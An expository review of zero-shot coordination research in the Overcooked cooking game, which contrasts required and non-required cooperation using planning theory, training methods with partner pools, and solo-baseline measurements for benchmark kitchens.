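# Required and non-required cooperation in multi-agent tasks, and what the difference means for zero-shot coordination

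## What does it mean to cooperate with a partner never met before?

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that works well with a partner the first time they meet. The partner may be another program or a person. Much of the research uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and try to serve as much onion soup as they can before time runs out.

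One of the standard kitchens, Counter Circuit, is a ring-shaped corridor around a long counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. A cook can pick up an onion, walk round the ring, drop it in a pot and go back for the next. Two cooks can both do this for the whole game, each making soup alone apart from the odd collision. Or one cook can stay by the onions and put them on the counter for the other to pick up from the far side and drop in the pots, which saves the long walk. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2025) calls the first strategy individual and the second coordinated. The individual strategy earns a moderate score with any partner but never a top one. The coordinated strategy is faster, but only if the other cook joins in; otherwise the onions sit on the counter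 and the effort of putting them there is wasted.

In another kitchen, Forced Coordination, the cooks have to cooperate. A counter cuts the room in two, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and serving counter on the other. The cooks can't serve a meal unless one passes onions and dishes across to the other.

*Who is Helping Whom* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) uses these two kitchens to illustrate a distinction that Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati introduced in 2016 for planning problems. Forced Coordination is required cooperation (RC), because neither cook could reach the goal alone. Counter Circuit is non-required cooperation (non-RC), because one cook could, even if two would be faster. A score in Counter Circuit therefore doesn't show whether both cooks took part, since one could have made every soup, whereas any soup served in Forced Coordination proves that both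 did.

The kitchens and rules come from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). A soup takes three onions in one pot and 20 timesteps of cooking. A cook must then fetch a dish, put the soup in it and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook holds one object at a time, so each soup takes three trips with an onion and one with a dish, which is why the walk around the ring slows the team so much. On each timestep a cook moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. Onions and dishes never run out. A standard game lasts 400 timesteps, about a minute, and a score of 200 means ten soups. Later studies often use other lengths, and raw scores from games of different lengths are not comparable.

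### The game in formal terms

Formally, the kitchen is a two-player cooperative Markov game. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define such a game by six ingredients:

- S, the set of states. One state records where both cooks stand, what they hold, and what is in every pot and on every counter.
- A, the set of actions open to each cook.
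- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state from the present state and the two cooks' actions.
- R, the reward function, which assigns one number to a state and a pair of actions. Both cooks receive that same number.
- ρ₀, the probability distribution of the starting state.
- H, the horizon, or how long the game lasts.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and actions, not on how the cooks reached that state.

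A policy, written π, is a cook's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability for each action in each state or, for an agent with memory, after each history of play. Two policies together have an expected score, the reward summed over the game and averaged over chance:

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ¹, aₜ²) ]

Some authors also discount later rewards slightly. In Overcooked, the reward R is 20 when the team delivers a soup and 0 otherwise, regardless of who fetched the onions or whether the onions crossed the counter.

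A best response to a partner's policy π₂ is a policy π that maximises the score J(π, π₂). If each cook's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair is in a Nash equilibrium, and neither cook can raise the score by changing alone. Both ways of working in Counter Circuit can plausibly be equilibria. If the partner never takes anything off the counter, an onion left there is wasted, so the best response is to carry one's own. If the partner waits by the pots for onions, the best response is to pass them. The best way to cook in Counter Circuit therefore depends on the other cook's policy.

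Such agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. It controls both cooks, and the learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the score the copies reach together. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but Carroll and colleagues use a small example to show why it may not do as well in a kitchen. In a competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent expects a reward of 3, and when the human blunders it gets 7. In the cooperative version, the program aims for a reward of 8, which it can get only if the human also makes the right move. The human makes the wrong one, and they get 1, the worst possible outcome. A partner's mistake, unlike an opponent's, hurts both players, especially if the agent did not anticipate it.

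Coordination with a new partner can fail even if the partner makes no mistake. Agents that train together settle on conventions, many of them arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the card game Hanabi that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human would understand straight away. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a simple lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, they get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. An agent in self-play learns to always pull the same one of the nine, and scores a perfect 1 with itself. A second agent, trained separately, also scores 1 with itself, but it has probably settled on a different lever. If each is equally likely to have settled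 on any of the nine, they match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Two agents that both pulled the tenth lever would get 0.9 every time.

### Two senses of zero-shot coordination

Hu and colleagues posed zero-shot coordination as a problem for designers. Suppose several firms build driverless cars that will meet in traffic situations nobody has planned for. The firms cannot agree in advance on a strategy for each situation, but they could agree on a learning rule, and the problem is which one to choose. In this narrow sense of zero-shot coordination, the partner at test time is a stranger, but its designers used the same method to build it to coordinate with strangers. Hu and colleagues contrast this with ad hoc teamwork, an older problem in which an agent joins an existing team and has to learn about its teammates while playing.

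Their proposal, other-play, trains an agent with a partner while randomly relabelling the partner's levers (or, in general, its states and actions) in ways that don't change the game. Because this shuffles the nine identical levers, the two can't rely on both choosing a particular one of them. The tenth lever has a different payoff and is never relabelled, so the agent learns to choose it.

The narrow problem may not be the right one. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), who include one of the inventors of other-play, defined a precise version in which players share a learning algorithm but have no shared names for actions and observations. They showed that other-play is not optimal there, because several incompatible policies can tie for best and other-play has no consistent way of choosing among them. Adding a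 tie-breaking rule makes it optimal. But zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without arbitrary tie-breaking, and they concluded that the formal problem does not capture the aims of the field.

Researchers still use the narrow sense when they test agents. In one common test, cross-play between seeds, they train the same algorithm several times from different random starting points, then pair the resulting agents. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high score on this test necessary but not sufficient, since agents that cannot work with others trained by the same algorithm are unlikely to work with anyone else. A high score calls for further caution in a non-RC kitchen, where two agents that each cook alone and keep out of each other's way could do well without ever relying on each other.

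In the broad sense, the partner can be anyone the agent did not train with, including people. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as generalising from a limited set of training partners to others who may behave quite differently. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "zero-shot cooperation" and states the goal as maximising the expected score J(π_A, π_H), where π_A is the agent's policy and π_H is a human policy drawn from an unknown distribution. This broad sense is the one that matters for the difference between RC and non-RC tasks. A person who starts putting onions on the counter has not agreed to any learning rule, and the test is whether the agent picks them up.

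"Zero-shot" rules out practice and further training, but an agent can still adapt during the game. If its policy takes account of the history of play, it can notice after a few seconds that its partner is passing onions, and respond. Yu and colleagues recommend such policies for this reason.

### Training with many partners

If an agent becomes rigid because it has only played with itself, the natural remedy is to give it more partners. Biswas and colleagues examined cooperation under four methods from 2021 to 2023 that do this in different ways. The common approach is to build a varied pool of partners, then freeze them and train one new agent to score well with the whole pool.

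*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduces Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the simplest of these methods. FCP trains 32 agents separately in self-play and keeps three snapshots of each, from the beginning, middle and end of training. Training the agents separately gives them different conventions, and the snapshots add a range of skill levels.

*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEP. In the first stage, MEP gives partners extra reward for actions that the pool as a whole seldom takes, which encourages them to behave differently from one another. In the second stage, the new agent trains more often with the partners it finds hardest, so that it cannot do well by coordinating only with the easy ones.

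Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), developed by Yu and colleagues, is based on the observation that people do not always try to maximise the score. It gives each partner a private reward with random weights on events such as picking up a particular ingredient, discards partners that behave too much alike, and fills half of the final pool with MEP partners. The agent that trains with this pool still maximises the ordinary score.

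Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE), introduced in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), grows its pool one member at a time. Before joining, each new agent trains partly with itself and partly with existing members, favouring those that coordinate badly with the rest. Biswas and colleagues simplify when they list COLE with the other three as a two-stage method, whereas Wang and colleagues put it in a separate class of methods whose populations evolve.

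The weak point of this approach is the pool of training partners. An agent can learn to take onions off the counter only if some partner in training puts them there. Yu and colleagues describe a kitchen where tomato soup is possible but slower to make than onion soup. All 32 partners in their FCP pool converged on onion soup because it scored best, so the pool had little variety and the final agent never learned to help with tomatoes. When a human partner preferred tomato soup, the agent spoiled it by adding onions to the pot. HSP partly fixes this by giving partners random private rewards, which may favour unusual habits that training on the ordinary score would have removed.

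In newer work, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues split the agent in two, with a manager that picks the next sub-task (say, "place onion on counter") and a worker that carries it out. *PopGen* (2026) generates varied partners in another way, and its tests include cooks that do only half the job, such as filling the pot but never serving. Chirra and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to write a policy as a computer program and improve it through self-play, instead of training a neural network for the game. These programs got the best cross-play scores in all six kitchens tested from Overcooked V2, a later benchmark in which each cook has only a partial view. In one kitchen, ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 points with themselves and 36 with agents from other runs, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 and 196. Chirra and colleagues report that the programs also work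 with those written by models from other families. This is a large advance, but the Overcooked V2 results are still closer to the narrow sense, because the partners there were also programs that language models had written to coordinate with strangers.

Zhang and colleagues address the broad sense. They count over 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of which vary the partners but keep the kitchen fixed. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, varies both. It also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, which is hard to do without anticipating its partner. Playing with 73 human participants, the agent scored higher than agents trained with FCP, MEP and three other methods. The participants played in Counter Circuit and in Coordination Ring, another kitchen where one cook can make soup alone, so the extra points could have come from quicker cooking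 or fewer collisions as easily as from more passing.

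## When does a task require more than one agent?

The distinction between RC and non-RC tasks comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Later work cites the version by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2016), but Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) had already set out most of it in a preprint with the same title, *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*.

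Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati complained that researchers built and compared planners for teams without asking whether the problems needed a team. If one agent is enough, a planner can find a plan for that agent and then divide the steps among several agents to save time, which is easier than planning for several agents from the start. A planner that could only do this might still look excellent, because most of the problem sets in a 2015 competition for multi-agent planners, they reported, needed several agents only for efficiency. Judging cooperation by scores in Counter Circuit has much the same problem. They also wanted to help human supervisors tell, when a robot fails at a job, whether the job is impossible or just needs a second robot.

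### The definition

A planning problem describes the world with variables, such as a parcel's location, each of which has one value at a time. An action changes some variables and may require other variables, which it doesn't change, to have particular values. For example, loading a parcel onto a truck changes the parcel's location and requires the truck to be where the parcel is.

A multi-agent planning problem has four parts, ⟨V, Φ, I, G⟩:

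- V, the variables.
- Φ, a team of at least two agents, each with its own set of actions.
- I, the initial state.
- G, the goal, meaning the values that certain variables must have at the end.

A plan is a list of steps, each naming an agent and an action. The agents act one at a time and every action is instantaneous. The problem is solvable if some plan leads from I to G. Zhang and Kambhampati then define three properties:

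- A problem is k-agent solvable if some group of k agents from the team can reach the goal without the others.
- A problem has required cooperation if it is solvable but not 1-agent solvable.
- A problem is minimally k-agent solvable if it is k-agent solvable but not (k−1)-agent solvable.

In these terms, Counter Circuit is 1-agent solvable and Forced Coordination is minimally 2-agent solvable. The starting positions are part of the task. If both cooks in Forced Coordination started on the side with the onions, neither could reach the pots, so the task would be unsolvable and wouldn't count as RC. The definition doesn't include speed, so adding a deadline or a target score can change whether a task requires more than one agent.

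The analysis makes two further simplifying assumptions. First, the goal can't mention the agents themselves, because a goal such as "both robots are back at base" would trivially make both necessary. Second, agents affect each other only through the rest of the world, so one truck never blocks another's road. Cooks in a narrow corridor do block each other, but a planner can still represent this by treating "this square is occupied" as a fact about the kitchen. Doing so somewhat weakens the results below.

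### Why there is no quick general test

Deciding whether a problem has required cooperation (RC) is, in the worst case, as hard as planning itself. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete question is as hard as any in the class, and nobody knows a fast general method for answering one. Planning remains this hard even if no action has more than two preconditions, as Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*.

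A problem has required cooperation (RC) if the team can solve it but no agent can solve it alone. Zhang and Kambhampati test for this by checking whether the team can solve the problem, then checking each agent in turn. Each check is an ordinary planning problem, so the whole test stays within PSPACE.

Deciding whether a task requires cooperation (RC) is at least as hard as single-agent planning, because we can turn any single-agent problem into a question about RC. Suppose we don't know whether an agent A can reach its goal.

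1. Add a second agent, B, with only one action, which achieves the goal at once.
2. Make B's action depend on a new fact that is false at the start, say that a lamp is on.
3. Give A an action that switches on the lamp and that A can take immediately.

The new problem is solvable, since A can switch on the lamp and B can then achieve the goal. B can't do it alone, because the lamp is off. One agent is therefore enough only if A can reach the goal by itself, so the new problem has RC exactly when the original problem has no solution. A quick test for RC would then quickly determine whether any given planning problem can be solved. Finding the smallest sufficient number of agents is also PSPACE-complete.

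It is still easy to see that a cook who can't reach the pots can't make soup. But no shortcut works for every problem, so Zhang and Kambhampati looked for causes of required cooperation that a program could check quickly.

### When the agents differ

The most obvious reason for needing a team is that its members can do different things. To compare agents, Zhang and Kambhampati remove the agent's name from each variable and action, so that "truck 1 drives from the post office to the airport" becomes "someone drives from the post office to the airport". Agents can then differ in three ways:

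- Domain: they share a variable, but it can take different values. Two trucks both have a location, but each can only be in its own city.
- Variables: one has a variable that another lacks. A planetary rover with a camera has a variable recording that it is equipped for imaging, and a rover without a camera does not.
- Capabilities: one has actions that another lacks. A plane can fly and a truck can't.

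Any of these differences can make cooperation necessary. Delivering a parcel to an address away from the airport in another city takes at least a plane and a truck. But a difference may also be irrelevant. A parcel that only has to cross town doesn't need a plane, even if the team has one.

The paper's preprint counts a team as mixed if some agent has something that none of the others has. This works for two agents but can fail for three. For example, a job might require drilling, welding and painting, and the team might have one robot that can drill and weld, another that can weld and paint, and a third that can paint and drill. No robot can do the job alone, but two robots have each skill, so the preprint's test would treat all three as identical. The other version, by Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, instead checks whether the rest of the team has something that a given agent lacks,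 which is true for all three robots. Zhang and Kambhampati had already made this correction in their 2014 workshop slides.

Zhang and Kambhampati test whether such differences are the only reason a task needs a team by imagining a "super agent" that combines every agent's values, variables and actions. A vehicle that could both drive and fly could deliver the parcel alone, and a rover with every sensor could do the work of several. A super agent could also solve most problems in the standard planning competitions alone. The real truck and plane still have to cooperate, because neither has the other's abilities.

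A super agent combines its members' abilities but not their starting positions, and it can't be in two places at once. The 2016 version therefore renames it the "transformer agent", which can take the form of any one member at a time, and restricts where it can change form. A truck-plane can complete the delivery only if there is an airport that both the truck and the plane can reach. Forced Coordination has no such meeting point, so a cook who could become either of the two would still be stuck on the side of the counter where it started.

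Where a transformer agent works, it makes planning easier. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati wrote a planner that solves the problem for one transformer agent and then divides the plan among the real agents. In a problem with six agents, this cut the number of possible actions to a sixth, from 54,912 to 9,152. Their planner solved 51 of 52 larger problems, while a version of one of the best planners from the 2015 competition solved 41. On the competition's problems, their planner was faster but produced somewhat worse plans.

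This success also shows that whether a task has RC depends on what one counts as an agent. Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati write that most of the competition's problem sets need several agents only for efficiency, but also that many planning problems have RC once trucks and planes count as agents, as they did in that competition. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. If the trucks and planes are instead the equipment of one delivery company, there is only one agent and no cooperation. Robotics researchers face the same choice. In *MAWAM*, a study of robots that handle objects together, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count a two-armed robot as one agent. Lifting a box that takes two arms is then a solo task for that robot, but has RC for a pair of one-armed robots.

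### When the agents are identical

One might expect identical agents to need each other only for things they must do at the same moment, like lifting a heavy table. Zhang and Kambhampati found two other causes. (The preprint calls RC with unlike agents type-1 and RC with identical agents type-2, and the 2016 version swaps the numbers.)

A task can require more than one agent when an agent can't undo a change. Suppose two trucks and two parcels are at place a. One parcel must go to b and the other to c, and the only roads are one-way, from a to b and from a to c. A truck that delivers to b can't come back, so the job needs both trucks. If one ran on petrol and the other on diesel, they would count as unlike agents, but that difference would not be why both are needed. Limited supplies have the same effect. A robot may have every ability a job requires and still run out of battery before the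 end.

Forced Coordination can go under this heading or the previous one. A modeller can treat the cooks as different because each can stand only on its own side, or as identical cooks in a kitchen with no path between the sides. The task requires two cooks under either description.

The other cause is a loop of dependencies, which Zhang and Kambhampati illustrate with a burglary. Two identical burglars are in room 1 with a diamond, and the goal is to move it to room 2. The door between the rooms is open, but it locks as soon as anyone takes the diamond, and the switch that unlocks it is in room 2.

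A single burglar can't do it. If he takes the diamond, he is locked in with it and can't get to the switch. If he goes to room 2 first, he can reach the switch but not the diamond, and once he returns for the diamond he is back where he began. Two burglars need five steps:

1. Burglar 2 walks into room 2 while the door is open.
2. Burglar 1 takes the diamond, and the door locks.
3. Burglar 2 presses the switch, and the door unlocks.
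4. Burglar 1 walks into room 2 with the diamond.
5. Burglar 1 puts it down.

A task can require two agents even if they never have to act at the same time. For example, a burglary requires two burglars if someone must be on each side of a door when it locks, because one burglar can't be in both places.

Zhang and Kambhampati generalize this with a causal graph, which has a point for each variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if some action requires the first to have a certain value, leaves the first unchanged, and changes the second. A plain line joins two variables if some action changes both. In the burglary, taking the diamond changes the diamond's location and the lock, so a line joins them. A burglar must be in the right room to take the diamond or press the switch, so arrows run from the burglar's location to the diamond's location and to the lock. The door must be unlocked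 for anyone to walk through it, so an arrow also runs from the lock to the burglar's location. The two arrows between the burglar's location and the lock form a causal loop.

The same graph also shows one-way changes. A set of variables with no plain lines to anything outside it is traversable if an agent can take it from any combination of values to any other, assuming the agent can freely set whatever has arrows leading into the set. The truck's location in the one-way example fails this test because the truck cannot return to a. The burglary passes, because a burglar who could move freely could put the diamond and the lock into any state, and a burglar who could set the lock freely could walk anywhere. But a burglar alone with the diamond needs the door open to move, and needs to move to open the door.

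### When any one agent is enough

Theorem 1 of the paper states that these are the only causes. If a problem is solvable, the agents are identical, and their causal graph is traversable and contains no causal loop, then any single agent can reach the goal.

The proof builds a plan level by level. Without loops, one can sort the variables into levels so that all arrows run downwards. Variables on the top level don't depend on any others, so an agent can take them through any series of values. Now suppose that an agent can do this for the top k levels. Changing a variable on the next level may require the variables above it to have certain values at certain moments. By assumption, the agent can arrange those values, and doing so doesn't disturb the next level. Once the next level has reached its target, the agent sets the levels above to theirs. Repeating this down to the bottom gives one agent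 a plan for the whole goal.

The theorem works in only one direction, as Zhang, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out. A problem with a loop or a one-way change may still be solvable by one agent. If the switch in the burglary were in room 1, the causal graph would have the same loop, but a lone burglar could take the diamond, press the switch and walk out. In Counter Circuit, nobody can turn a finished soup back into onions, so the kitchen is not traversable and the theorem doesn't apply, yet one cook can make soup alone. So in Overcooked, the causes explain why a kitchen might need two cooks, but finding them doesn't prove that it does.

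For identical agents there is also an upper limit on how many a problem can need. The idea is to place an agent at every value that matters, so that no agent has to change it. With a burglar already in each room, neither has to walk to the switch, and the loop breaks. In general, one takes every variable describing an agent that lies on a loop, adds any other agent variables that depend on those, and multiplies the numbers of possible values:

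k ≤ ∏ |D(v)|

where |D(v)| is the number of values of variable v. In the burglary the only such variable is the burglar's location, which has two values, so the limit is 2. That is also the number the job needs.

The limit holds only if the graph is traversable, the agents can choose their starting states, no action changes both an agent's variable and another variable, and every loop passes through an agent's variable. For the loop condition, the preprint has "no" where the 2016 version has "all", and only the later wording fits the proof. A corollary drops the conditions on traversability and loops and multiplies over all agent variables instead. Overcooked, modeled in the obvious way, breaks the condition on actions because picking up an onion changes both what the cook is holding and where the onion is.

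The argument also seems to have a gap when agents carry things. A burglar in room 2 can't put down a diamond that the other burglar is holding, so somebody still has to walk through the door. This isn't a problem in the burglary, but suppose three parcels wait at one end of a one-way road, and each becomes available only when the previous one has arrived at the other end. A truck can't return after a delivery, so the job takes three trucks. But a truck's location has only two values, so the corollary would put the limit at two. The definition of RC and Theorem 1 don't depend on this argument, but the limit is not safe to use for tasks that are mostly carrying, such as cooking in Overcooked.

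### Actions that take two agents at once

The planning analysis leaves out joint actions. Zhang and Kambhampati note that allowing them can only add cases of RC, and recent work in robotics offers many examples. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, two robots with two arms each must carry a tray without toppling the blocks stacked on it. *Discovery-Probability Graph Planning for Embodied Agents in Tasks with Hidden Cooperation Requirements* (2026) describes household tasks in which some objects take two agents to handle, and the agents find out which ones only by trying to grasp them. The definition of RC already covers these tasks, since no single agent can finish them, but the list of causes does not.

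Tang and colleagues, apparently without drawing on the planning work, call a task "multi-agent-necessary" if no agent can complete it alone but the team can. This verbal definition matches RC, but their formula tests whether a single agent with the whole team's abilities could succeed, which is a test for a super agent. The difference hardly matters for their robots, whose arms and cameras add up when pooled. It would matter for the burglars. Two identical burglars have the same abilities, so if only abilities are pooled, the formula would wrongly classify the job as not needing two agents.

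### "All" and "each"

Later authors have restated the distinction in ways that don't quite match the original definition. Biswas, Kambhampati and colleagues write that "all team members must participate" in an RC task, while in a non-RC task "individuals can independently complete the task". Under the original definition, a task is RC if no agent can do it alone, even if some of the agents aren't needed. It is non-RC if at least one agent can do it alone, even if others can't.

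If a third cook joins Forced Coordination on the side with the onions, the task still has RC, because no cook can make soup alone. But the task needs only one cook on each side, so either of the two by the onions can stand idle for the whole game, and it is false that "all team members must participate." For a team of n agents, that phrase would require the task to be minimally n-agent solvable, which is the same as RC only when n is 2.

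The non-RC half of the restatement can fail even with two agents. In a kitchen, one cook might be able to reach everything while the other, shut behind a counter, can reach only the dishes. The first cook can make soup alone, so the task is non-RC. Cooperation is optional for that cook, but the second can only pass dishes or do nothing.

Published examples can also be unclear about how many agents a task requires. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning*, a survey by Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017), defines a "group goal" as one that requires "the participation of all the agents". However, its formula requires only that every plan include actions by two different agents, and the next sentence uses the phrase "more than one agent". The survey's example involves a factory and two haulage firms that work in neighbouring areas. Raw materials have to pass from one firm to the other before the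 factory can use them, so this task needs all three agents. In a variation, a parcel has to get to the factory, and the firm in whose area it starts can deliver it alone, although handing it over halfway is better. This is therefore not a group goal, even though neither the factory nor the other firm could achieve it alone.

The restatement happens to be accurate for the two kitchens that Biswas and colleagues use, so it doesn't affect their results. But it would mislead anyone who applied it to larger teams or to cooks in unequal positions. If Forced Coordination had three cooks, two of them by the onions, a soup wouldn't prove that either of those two in particular had done anything. And in the kitchen where one cook can reach everything, the team can score well even if the other cook, who could never earn a point alone, does nothing.

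## How can one tell which kind of task a benchmark poses?

The planning definition leaves out time, whereas most learning benchmarks score how much the agents get done before time runs out. One therefore has to choose a target score before saying whether a game of Overcooked requires cooperation, and the answer can depend on the score chosen.

In a constructed example, one cook needs 50 timesteps to make and serve a soup, and two cooks never get in each other's way. One cook can make three soups in 150 timesteps, so the task is non-RC if the limit is 400. If the limit is 100, one cook can make only two, so the task has RC. Even then, the cooks don't have to do anything together, because each can make two soups alone by the deadline, for a total of four. The example assumes that both cooks can move in the same timestep, as they do in Overcooked. In the planning version they take turns.

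Now suppose that passing onions over a counter would let the pair finish a soup every 20 timesteps. In a game of 100 timesteps, what the cooks have to do depends on the target:

- For one or two soups, one cook is enough.
- For three or four, both cooks have to work, but they can work separately.
- For five, they have to pass onions.

A task with required cooperation (RC) requires every agent to participate, but it may not require them to interact. Testing an agent with an unfamiliar partner, though, is usually meant to show whether it can interact.

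In Counter Circuit, whether the cooks need to cooperate depends on the target. The task is non-RC, but they have to pass onions over the middle counter to get a perfect score, according to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024).

Simple Spread, one of a set of small simulated worlds called Multi-Particle Environments, requires every agent to take part but involves no handovers. Several agents have to cover several landmarks, and no agent can cover two at once. The agents still need some coordination to avoid choosing the same landmark. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents' moves depended more on their teammates' private histories in this task than in two others from the set.

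### Four kinds of interdependence

Research on teamwork has a finer vocabulary for this. Biswas and colleagues list four kinds of interdependence between the members of a team:

- Pooled: the members work independently, and the team's result combines what each has done. Two cooks who each make their own soups are an example.
- Sequential: one member's work has to come before another's. One cook puts an onion on the counter, and the other picks it up and cooks it.
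- Reciprocal: the members take turns, so the work goes back and forth. One cook passes a dish, and the other fills it and passes it back to be served.
- Team: the members work at the same time and may have to act jointly, like two robots carrying a tray.

These kinds describe how the work fits together, but not whether it has to be done that way. Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who study the design of human-machine teams, distinguish required dependence, where one party lacks an ability, from opportunistic dependence, where relying on the other party is merely useful.

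The two distinctions are independent of each other. Passing onions creates a sequential dependence in both Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, but the dependence is required in the first and opportunistic in the second. In the constructed kitchen with a target of three soups in 100 timesteps, the dependence is pooled but still required, although each cook lacks time rather than ability.

### Measuring what one agent can do alone

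In practice, one can check by measuring the solo baseline, the score one agent reaches when its partner stands idle or is removed. The starting positions may be unequal, so the baseline is worth measuring from each. S₁ and S₂ denote the best possible solo scores from the two positions, and J denotes the team's score.

- If S₁ and S₂ are both zero, any score at all shows that both agents took part.
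- If J is no higher than the larger of S₁ and S₂, one agent could have earned all of it.
- If J is higher than either but no higher than S₁ + S₂, both agents took part, but they may have worked separately.
- If J is higher than S₁ + S₂, separate work can't explain it.

In the constructed kitchen with 100 timesteps, S₁ and S₂ are two soups each, so only a fifth soup would show that the cooks had helped each other. The last test is strict because two cooks working separately must share pots that a lone cook could use freely. They will often make fewer soups than the sum of S₁ and S₂, and a pair could help each other a good deal without exceeding that sum.

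These inferences depend on knowing the best possible solo scores, which an experiment may not find. An agent trained with a partner may have learned to wait by the pots for onions, so if its partner stands idle, it will score zero even in a kitchen where one cook could make soup. A measured solo score is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible one. A score of zero doesn't prove that the task needs two cooks, although a single soup served alone proves that one is enough. Training an agent specifically to work alone can give a better estimate.

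In ordinary Overcooked, one can also identify RC from the floor plan, although recognising it is hard in general. A lone cook can serve a soup if and only if the floor it can walk on touches an onion supply, a pot, a dish supply and the serving counter. This check would be useful for *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* by Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), a benchmark in which a program generates new training kitchens by moving walls, pots and supplies. One extra wall can turn a non-RC kitchen into one with RC, or make soup impossible.

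The floor plan doesn't show how much a partner gets in the way. Blocked Corridor, one of the kitchens that Wang and colleagues use, has two halves joined by a passage only one cook wide. One cook can carry everything through it alone, but only while the other waits in a spare spot, so a good partner has to know when to move. The solo baseline may be zero if an idle partner stands in the passage, but it will be above zero if the experimenter removes the partner. Reporting both figures would show how much of the difficulty comes from blocking.

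### Partners who are nearly absent

A partner that moves at random is a rough substitute for an idle one, although it can block the way or occasionally do something useful. Mahlau and colleagues tested their agent, Albatross, with simulated partners ranging from random to highly skilled. Albatross estimates a partner's competence from the partner's moves. In one example, it starts the next soup while a competent partner serves the finished one, but if it judges the partner to be weak, it fetches a dish and serves the soup itself. Working alone is sensible when a partner does nothing useful, but it means that a good score with a weak partner may come mostly from solo work.

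The same problem affects a common test partner, a program trained to imitate recordings of people playing Overcooked. Mahlau and colleagues report that 58% of the actions in those recordings are "do nothing", and they suspect that the game ran too fast for people to react. The imitators therefore stand still most of the time, so an agent paired with one is close to playing alone.

Carroll and colleagues made a cook take a random action after being stuck for more than three timesteps, and a later group also prevented the imitator from choosing to stand still. Mahlau and colleagues used both fixes, and their method, Albatross, scored 37.6% more on average than the previous best method. It beat every rival in four of the five original kitchens. The exception was Forced Coordination, the only one of the five where a cook can't make up for a poor partner by doing all the work. The gains may have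 come from better cooperation, but better solo cooking would produce the same pattern. A solo baseline for each agent would help distinguish the two explanations.

A baseline also has to come from the same version of the game as the team's score. Mahlau and colleagues warn that versions of Overcooked differ greatly in difficulty. In some, a cook can start a pot before all the ingredients are in, which makes a worthless soup.

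### The cooking benchmarks

Four of the five original Overcooked kitchens are non-RC by the floor-plan test. The table also includes two of the kitchens that Wang and colleagues use.

| Kitchen | Can one cook serve a soup alone? | What the cooks can gain from each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Yes | Mainly staying out of each other's way in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Yes, from either side | One fills the shared pots and the other serves |
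| Coordination Ring | Yes | Walking in compatible directions and passing objects over the counter |
| Forced Coordination | No | Onions and dishes for one cook, cooking and serving for the other |
| Counter Circuit | Yes | Passing onions saves a long walk |
| Blocked Corridor | Yes, if the other keeps clear | Passing objects over spare counters, and making way |
| Bothway Coordination | Unclear from the description | Passing ingredients in both directions |

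In Asymmetric Advantages, cooks can help each other without passing anything over a counter. They stand in separate areas, each with its own onions and serving counter, and share two pots in the middle. One cook has a short walk from the onions to the pots, and the other has a short walk from the pots to the serving counter. They do best if the first fills the pots and the second serves the soup, but each can do both jobs alone.

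Bothway Coordination is harder to classify. Wang and colleagues write that both cooks can reach onions and pots, but that the plates and the serving counter are "placed to one side", so the two still have to cooperate to finish an order. This is true if the plates are on one side and the serving counter is on the other. But if both are on the same side, the cook there can finish an order alone, and only the other cook depends on its partner. Removing each cook in turn would show whether the remaining one can still finish an order.

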